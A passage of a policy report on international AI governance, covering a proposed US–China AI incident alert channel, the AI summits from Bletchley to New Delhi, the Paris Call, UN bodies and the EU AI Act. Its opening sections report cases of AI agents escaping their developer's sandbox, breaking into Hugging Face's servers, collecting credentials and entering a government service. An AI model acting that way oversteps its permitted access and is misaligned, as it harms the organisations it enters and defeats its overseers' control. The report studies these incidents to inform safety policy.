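Hugging Face therefore knew for at least four days that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. The agents were OpenAI's, but the company did not connect them with the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others.

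#### Would the channel have helped?

Until 20 July, the channel would have failed at the second step, noticing. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had asked Washington on 17 July whether an American model was responsible. Washington would presumably have asked the developers, and OpenAI could truthfully have said it knew of no such break-in. Three days later, that answer would have looked like a lie. A useful channel would therefore have to carry questions and corrections as well as alerts, and a government answering a question should say whether it has checked its developers' systems or has merely heard nothing from them.

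Whether the intrusion met the threshold depends on whose wording applies. It was a discrete event caused by unexpected behaviour, and the agents took over several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours. But the companies' own security teams dealt with it, so it did not clearly require the large-scale response in Karson and Koh's definition. Bessent's wording fits better, because a group of agents that can find unknown flaws and take over a major technology company's servers could threaten national security elsewhere. A threshold that excluded this case would probably be too high, because it was a loss of control and only luck determined which company the agents reached.

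An alert on 20 July could have told Beijing three useful things:

- The attacker was a company's test that had gone wrong, and no government had ordered it.
- The agents had used particular flaws in Artifactory, so Chinese companies with the same software should check their systems.
- The agents had collected other organisations' passwords and keys, some of which might belong to Chinese users.

The last two would have been the most valuable, because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and had practical reasons to worry. But the head start would have been short, because Willison was already writing on 22 July about OpenAI's part in the attack.

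The alert would also have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had an unreleased model capable of all this and had failed to contain it. American officials might have hesitated to share either fact. In this case OpenAI published both within weeks, so secrecy would have gained the officials little.

### Other incidents of 2026

Between July and September, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. In another OpenAI case, EconoTimes reports, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service in June. The service provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. The damage was slight, but if the service had been Chinese, China's government might have mistaken the intrusion for espionage.

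These cases suggest that Washington would have sent most of the alerts if the channel had existed that summer. That imbalance could make American officials reluctant to use it. It could also lead Beijing to see the channel as a way to learn about American models while taking on few obligations itself.

At least one incident involved a Chinese model. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, Moonshot AI's model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped convince Beijing of how powerful its own open models were. In that case, an American company held evidence of a Chinese problem. Bessent's November description of the channel, in which each country reports incidents involving its own models, would not obviously cover a US warning to China about a Chinese model. Such a warning might be easier to send, though, because the sender would not be admitting a failure of its own.

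The channel would have had more difficulty preventing a military near miss in the spring of 2026. According to Huxiu, which credits CNN, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary disasters to pay attention to this one.

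Huxiu suggests that the near miss prompted the channel, noting that CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. Neither government has made that connection, and officials were already planning the talks in early September. The channel probably would not have helped. The officers who believed the report did not know that an AI system had failed, and they would have been very unlikely to warn Beijing before boarding one of its ships. The important safeguard was having a second person check the chatbot's work.

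### Earlier hotlines and accident notices

#### Moscow and Washington

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after diplomatic messages had travelled far too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph company's messenger, and the ambassador could only pray that he would arrive.

The US–Soviet hotline was originally a teleprinter link. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that they would quickly notice a fault. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American naval ship *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. An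 AI alert would need to do much the same, explaining alarming activity before the other side drew its own conclusion.

The line worked partly because of its equipment and routine, but mostly because both leaders feared an accidental nuclear war and wanted to hear from each other in a crisis. It is less certain that American and Chinese leaders feel that way about AI.

#### Beijing and Washington

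The record between the United States and China is much worse. China did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Karson and Koh add that China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and again in 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. China had not formally suspended the link either time, but its silence in 2022 was part of a protest in which it also cancelled several other military talks after Pelosi's visit.

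These failures were political, so a faster connection would not have prevented them. In 1999 and 2001 the Americans were trying to explain incidents that had killed Chinese citizens, and Chinese leaders had reasons not to be seen talking to them. An AI accident that harmed people in China would put both governments in much the same position as in those years.

A written alert can be useful even if the recipient talks to no one. Chinese engineers could act on a list of compromised software while their leaders refused to take calls. Keeping the channel separate from other disputes would also help. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that chip export controls stayed out of the New York talks, which gave Beijing less opportunity to bargain over the two together. But the trade negotiators still run the dialogue, so the separation is incomplete.

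#### Nuclear accidents

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is perhaps the closest precedent, because it deals with a country's failures at home. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days. It made a brief announcement only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and both the United States and China have joined it.

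The convention settles several questions that the AI channel has left open. A country must give notice when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. It must report the time, exact place and nature of the accident "forthwith", and add technical details as they become available. Each country names a contact point available around the clock. The duty to notify depends on possible effects abroad, so a government can send a notice without admitting that anyone was at fault.

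An AI version could require notice whenever a model has entered a system in the other country without permission, or has escaped its developer's control and could enter one. This standard would be easier to apply than "national security" and would have covered the Hugging Face agents once OpenAI understood what had happened.

The convention has no inspectors and no penalties. It relies partly on governments knowing that a large release cannot stay secret for long, because detectors in neighbouring countries will find it and scientists can often trace its source. AI agents leave traces too, but as Hugging Face discovered, a victim can recognise that an intruder is an AI system without being able to tell whose it is. A government therefore has a better chance of keeping an AI accident secret than a large release.

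### Reasons to stay silent

The agents in the Hugging Face case used flaws in ordinary commercial software, which supports Sun Chenghao's argument that the channel needs only a shared vulnerability, not trust. But an alert mostly benefits the country that receives it, and most of the harm falls on the sender, which embarrasses itself, reveals something about its models and security, and may give its rival a propaganda story or an argument for tighter controls. The developer involved also risks lawsuits and lost customers. These risks are a good reason to take seriously Manoj Harjani's doubts about whether anyone would use the channel.

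Karson and Koh propose voluntary notices that assign no blame. This makes the channel easier to accept, particularly for an American administration that dislikes international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue but has warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But under a voluntary system, a government can keep quiet about the incidents that embarrass it most. A better compromise would be to require notice only in the few cases where a model has crossed the border, though without verification this would still depend on each side's honesty.

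Regular use would probably help more than stricter wording. Karson and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies, so that staff know each other and a message doesn't automatically signal a crisis. In China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests a suitable subject, which is how to build sandboxes that actually contain models. The two sides could also work through the Hugging Face case together as an exercise. Its facts are already public, so neither would have to reveal a secret. Each could promise not to publish the other's alerts or use them to justify sanctions. Neither could enforce that promise, but a government that broke it could expect to receive no more alerts.

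Officials cannot pass on what companies do not tell them, so the companies, which Harjani says are missing from the plans, need a different incentive. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar rule could protect a developer that told its government about an escaped model within hours, while leaving it open to penalties if it hid one. Bessent told Axios that people at the laboratories must accept responsibility for safety, but he did not propose a duty to report.

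Even a candid developer can report only the incidents it can detect. OpenAI eventually found its agents because they were running on its own computers. When someone else runs an open-weight model, its developer has no logs to examine and no credentials to cancel. Bessent's main worry about Chinese models is that people anywhere can obtain them, and that they have most of the ability of American models but none of the safeguards. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack a power grid, Beijing might know no more than the victim did. The first useful alert would then have to come from the country under attack.

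## What did the international AI summits achieve?

Most governments have no part in the US–China talks. Their main meetings on frontier AI have been the summits held so far at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits led to an international scientific report and a network of government testers, and leading companies used one of them to announce safety pledges. The summits have not led to any limit on what a developer may build, or to agreement on when a model is too dangerous to release.

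Each host set its own agenda, so the purpose of the series kept changing. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. The table gives the signatories of each summit's broadest declaration.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
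| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the opening day, the attending countries agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not. It gives developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. The governments "encourage" those developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities. Because the declaration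 only affirms and encourages, a company could ignore it without breaking any promise.

The Bletchley Declaration was more remarkable for its signatories than for its wording. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023), a Reuters report, lists both the United States and China among them. But on the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met leading developers and backed a separate statement on testing models before release. Later, too, China signed general declarations while the United States and its allies worked out the practical arrangements among themselves.

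The countries at Bletchley also supported a scientific assessment of AI's risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. *AI risk thresholds*, a paper by the European think tank CFG, cites the report as the best example of what the early summits could coordinate.

### Seoul, May 2024

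South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. They made innovation and inclusivity official aims alongside safety, which gave countries without a frontier developer more to discuss. Sixteen companies made safety pledges there, and governments issued two main texts.

In 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which supports efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes" and to build networks between them. The participants, listed in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), were the United States, Britain, the EU and eight other countries friendly to Washington. Their institutes formed a network that November.

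Ministers from a larger group signed a second text the next day, with the most ambitious promise of the series. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the countries would work together to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They would also develop safety tests that work across borders. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that the severe risks the ministers had in mind included a model that helps non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight.

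A shared threshold is the step between testing models in the same way and agreeing on limits. If governments agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, they can at least ask whether a given model exceeds that level. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not list China as a signatory, so even a successful effort to agree on thresholds would have left out the second most important country.

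The ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. CFG urged that summit to adopt interim thresholds and revise them as the science improved, but the French hosts planned a different agenda.

### Paris, February 2025

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how France renamed the meeting and expanded its focus to innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund for European AI.

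The timing helps explain the change. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* places the summit at the start of an international investment race, in which OpenAI had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and the Bank of China had offered $137 billion for AI infrastructure. A European host had good reason to worry that its companies would fall behind and that a conference about danger would not help them.

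The final declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, names safety as one of several qualities AI should have, in a list that includes "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe", according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the other priorities, including avoiding market concentration, protecting the future of work and making AI environmentally sustainable. China and the EU signed. Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 64, partly because only some include international bodies.

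#### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. The American objections are less well documented, but CSIS says the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

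Vice-President JD Vance had set out the new administration's attitude in his speech to the summit, saying he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, found the American refusal unsurprising after that. Britain wanted more substance on governance and security, while the United States wanted less international governance of any kind, so redrafting could not easily have satisfied both.

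Some people who worry about AI safety were pleased that the two countries refused to sign. Daniel Eth, a researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, argues that the United States should not sign a text that ignores weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The refusals therefore do not show that the United States and Britain cared less about these dangers than the signatories did, although Vance's speech suggests that the United States did not want a summit about them.

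#### What Paris produced

The Paris summit did produce some institutions, mostly outside frontier risk. A new public-interest AI platform is meant to support existing public and private projects and make them less fragmented, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. France and two UN agencies also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, describes it as a forum for companies, governments and researchers.

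The clearest example is an observatory that tracks how much electricity AI uses. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reports that the head of the International Energy Agency promised at the summit to launch it on 10 April. The agency launched it that day, along with a long report on energy and AI.

### New Delhi, February 2026, and Geneva, June 2027

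India hosted the first of the summits to be held in the Global South, and wanted to show that countries outside the small group of AI powers should have a say in the technology and a share of its benefits. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit ended with a $200 billion boost in investment, so the commercial side of the Paris meeting continued in New Delhi.

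The declaration says that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is "foundational to building trust", but it treats safety mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities across countries.

ThePrint (2026) lists the United States, Britain, China, the EU and Russia among the signatories of the New Delhi declaration. Early reports counted 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. The American position had not changed since Paris. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could sign because the declaration placed no demands on it. The declaration was the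 first text from the summit series since Bletchley that both the United States and China had accepted.

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), by the Indian news agency ANI, says the International Telecommunication Union and other UN bodies will be partners. The Swiss government has set aside almost 6 million francs and chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the preparations, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

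Switzerland's aims for the Geneva summit follow India's more than Britain's. In La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti emphasises participation by developing countries and closer links between rules, science and practical uses. The threats he names are arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He spoke in July 2026, just before the Hugging Face intrusion became public, so the agenda may well change before the summit opens.

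### Was safety diluted, or was this the price of wider membership?

Many safety researchers think the series lost its purpose in Paris. RUSI reports that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. Participants presented their work on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city, and the organisers gave the International AI Safety Report a back room. The physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the declaration's ambiguous pledges a step backwards, according to the Taipei Times (2025). He thought the summit should have responded to the safety report's findings and made voluntary commitments from the earlier summits binding.

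Others welcomed the change. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green prefer the Paris declaration to the earlier focus on existential threats because it takes up concerns that more people share. eTrade for all points out that the Paris text strengthened the treatment of nearer risks, such as market concentration and harm to jobs and consumers. Most countries have no frontier developer and cannot set the terms on which one releases a model, but AI will affect their workers, schools and languages. A government with nothing to gain from a summit will probably send a junior official or nobody, so on this view the summits needed a broader agenda to be relevant to most of the world.

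The signatures give this argument some support, since the number of signatories roughly tripled between Seoul and New Delhi as the texts moved away from frontier risk. But India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and several other developing countries had already signed a declaration about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so a safety agenda did not necessarily keep such countries away. RUSI also found that present-day harms received little attention in Paris. If so, much of the attention once given to remote dangers went to investment rather than to immediate harms.

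The loss for safety was also smaller than the change in the declarations suggests, because testers and scientists continued their work between summits. But ministers stopped trying to agree on thresholds. That effort needed political backing from a summit, and neither Paris nor New Delhi provided it.

### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), because the main summits largely leave out military uses. Support from the United States and China has shrunk at each meeting. Both endorsed a modest call to action in The Hague in 2023, only the United States endorsed the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in 2024, and neither signed the 20 principles from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Those principles cover matters such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command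 and thorough testing. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Neither the United States nor China would sign these non-binding principles in February, which is a reason for caution about the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November.

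### The Paris Call, November 2026

Macron himself put frontier safety back on the agenda on 9 November 2026, when he hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. He told them that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the summit series and much more specific than the declaration he had sponsored 21 months earlier.

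#### Signatories and absentees

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The declaration stayed open for others to join, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list has nine companies and does not include the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list.

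The signatures of Anthropic and OpenAI matter most, since their models held the top five places in the October ranking. Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and Hugging Face also signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Neither list includes a Chinese company or the EU as a body.

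#### The promises

The signatories made three groups of commitments.

- **Testing.** They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses a border.
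- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way. Governments will also give whistleblowers a confidential channel and protect them from retaliation.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, because it applies to models that a company has not released. Such a mechanism might have limited the damage from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, though only after someone at OpenAI noticed them. It could not stop an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. The declaration mentions the related problem of abliteration, which means altering an open model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but only notes "the importance of addressing that risk".

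Other passages are weaker than they seem. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so a developer in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with. The promise of independent testing is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits testers on its own terms can probably continue as before. On warnings, the declaration proposes only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

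CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call is too weak, and Stanciuc reports that it contains no shared risk limits. The text supports the criticism, since it sets no deadline for the common framework, the repository or the reporting system, and names nobody to check progress. The French and Dutch versions describe results on verification as urgent but don't explain who would verify what. The Canadian version leaves out the word "urgent".

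CeSIA had made a similar complaint about New Delhi in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). CeSIA wants an international agency to set common red lines and check whether developers respect them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some nuclear activities. No text from the summits comes close to setting up such a system.

The Paris Call also suggests that a government that wants detailed safety promises will have to start with a small group. Nine governments signed Macron's text, which had real safety content, within about a day, compared with about 60 for his broader declaration of 2025. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2025 declaration came from a full summit with months of preparation and the Paris Call is still open for signature.

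### Which promises were kept?

The summits achieved the most when a willing group could do the work without waiting for everyone else. Scientists could write a report, and an agency with its own staff and budget could open an observatory. The promise to set common risk thresholds, which required governments to agree on something that might later constrain their companies, has the weakest record.

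| Promise | Follow-up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: build a shared scientific understanding of the risks | International AI Safety Report | Kept. The first full edition came out in January 2025 |
| Seoul: build a network of AI safety institutes | A network of government testing bodies | Kept. The Paris Call refers to it as an existing network |
| Seoul: identify shared thresholds for severe risks | CFG proposed interim thresholds for the Paris summit | Not shown. The Paris Call still had no common limits in November 2026 |
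| Paris: open an observatory on AI's energy use | The International Energy Agency launched it | Kept. The agency announced the launch on 10 April 2025 |
| New Delhi: pool research capabilities across countries | A voluntary initiative | Not shown. The declaration describes the plan, which does not prove that anyone carried it out |
| Paris Call: publish test findings in a common format and a shared repository | No deadline | Too early to judge after four weeks |

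## What can the United Nations, the European Union and other countries do?

Other governments can act without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a forum open to every country, although it cannot order a developer to do anything. Since August 2026, the European Union has had the power to fine a developer or order a model off its market. Middle powers, meaning countries with substantial economies and technical skill but no leading developer, control markets, machines and electricity that the leaders need, but they have rarely used that control to demand safety.

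### The United Nations

The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss how to respond. The Dialogue has no mandate to set rules. Its official purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation, share lessons and help close digital divides.

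#### The scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. These rules greatly affect who sits on the panel, because one chosen only for knowledge of frontier models would probably consist mostly of Americans and Chinese.

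In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 proposed members by 117 votes to 2. China and most American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's role. Less than two years earlier, the General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored. The panel includes two Chinese experts and, despite the US vote, two American scientists.

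The panel and the Dialogue depend mainly on the UN's existing staff and on voluntary contributions, so neither can afford to run technical tests like those of Britain's AISI. The panel instead reviews research that others have published.

The panel's first report came out shortly before the Dialogue met in July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", with or without a malicious user. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also found that the United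 States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

The panel argues that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Yet the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. This was probably wise for a body that the United States had voted against, but it leaves governments to work out for themselves how much evidence is enough to act on. Despite this caution, some academics, including Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum, wrote in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

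#### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Over 3,000 people took part, including more than 60 ministers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before.

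The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. The European Union called the session "a unique moment", and its representative warned against a race to the bottom.

The session produced a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no negotiated text. The main themes were closing the gap between rich and poor countries, building skills and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. Frontier risk was one of many other subjects. The UN's earlier consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help explain this emphasis. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building capacity first, whereas most other groups chose safety.

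Capacity and safety overlap more than that ranking suggests. A country without computing power or trained staff cannot check whether an imported model is safe in local languages, and will struggle to respond when a model causes trouble. Guterres complained in his opening remarks that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", and he asked countries to align their testing methods so that "safety travels with the technology". But governments can spend years on training schemes and data centres without discussing what developers in California or Hangzhou should have to do.

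In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a sequenced roadmap to connect one session with the next. Such a roadmap would be useful because the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts were fairly positive about the Geneva session. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence AI governance, but others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

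#### Guterres's call for a framework

Guterres tried to supply a direction on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on governments to agree a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants it to contain:

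- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that cannot apply all this alone

The next day the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

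Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described the proposal as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On the ladder of coordination, this would be a voluntary common testing standard.

A common standard could help small countries. A ministry in Barbados has little chance of designing its own test for a frontier model, or of persuading OpenAI to take it. If sixty governments asked for the same safety documents before buying, each would need fewer experts and the developer would have more reason to answer. The shortage of expertise is severe. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries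 have six.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted something firmer. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. This would help if a model bought by a Barbadian bank misbehaved, but not if an agent attacked the bank from a data centre abroad, as happened to Hugging Face.

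The one-year deadline is optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to press for the framework. General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind member states. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trump spoke against strong international rules in Shenzhen four days before the Bridgetown meeting. The UN expected the United States to send a senior diplomat to that meeting and China to send experts. The General Assembly could still adopt a framework by majority vote without American support, but the companies the framework most needs to influence are American.

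The summit's result was modest. Its closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China voted for the UN panel and is also setting up its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

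Xinhua's *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that will follow the UN Charter. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Besides China, the report names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founding members. After signing an agreement like this, governments usually still have to ratify it, hire staff and agree on a budget.

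Critics see the organisation as a way for China to spread its influence. Tanner and colleagues say that China wants "to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". A host country usually has a strong say in an organisation's staff, money and agenda. Members that get training and computing power through Shanghai may well adopt Chinese models and technical standards, and later find it expensive to switch.

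One argument in its favour is that joining may make sense for countries such as Laos and Pakistan, whatever China's motives are. Apart from China, none of the founding members that Xinhua names has a developer near the frontier. Most had little influence over the early summits on AI safety. The American order of June 2026, which abruptly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, gave them a new reason to want a second supplier, and Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download and keep.

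Both accounts can be true, since China would gain influence by offering something that other countries want. For frontier safety, it matters more whether the organisation will ever ask anything of Chinese developers. It could, for example, require them to share safety test results with members that use their open-weight models. The organisation's published purpose would allow this but doesn't require it.

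Guterres gave the new organisation some of the UN's prestige by attending the signing. A day later in Shanghai, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). His Chinese hosts could take that as criticism of Washington, but it applies equally to China.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore face the same obligations as Mistral AI in Paris. In the United States, by contrast, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release.

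#### From ordinary models to systemic risk

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Heavier duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a model capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate that number with a simple rule, in which *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in the training data:

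operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

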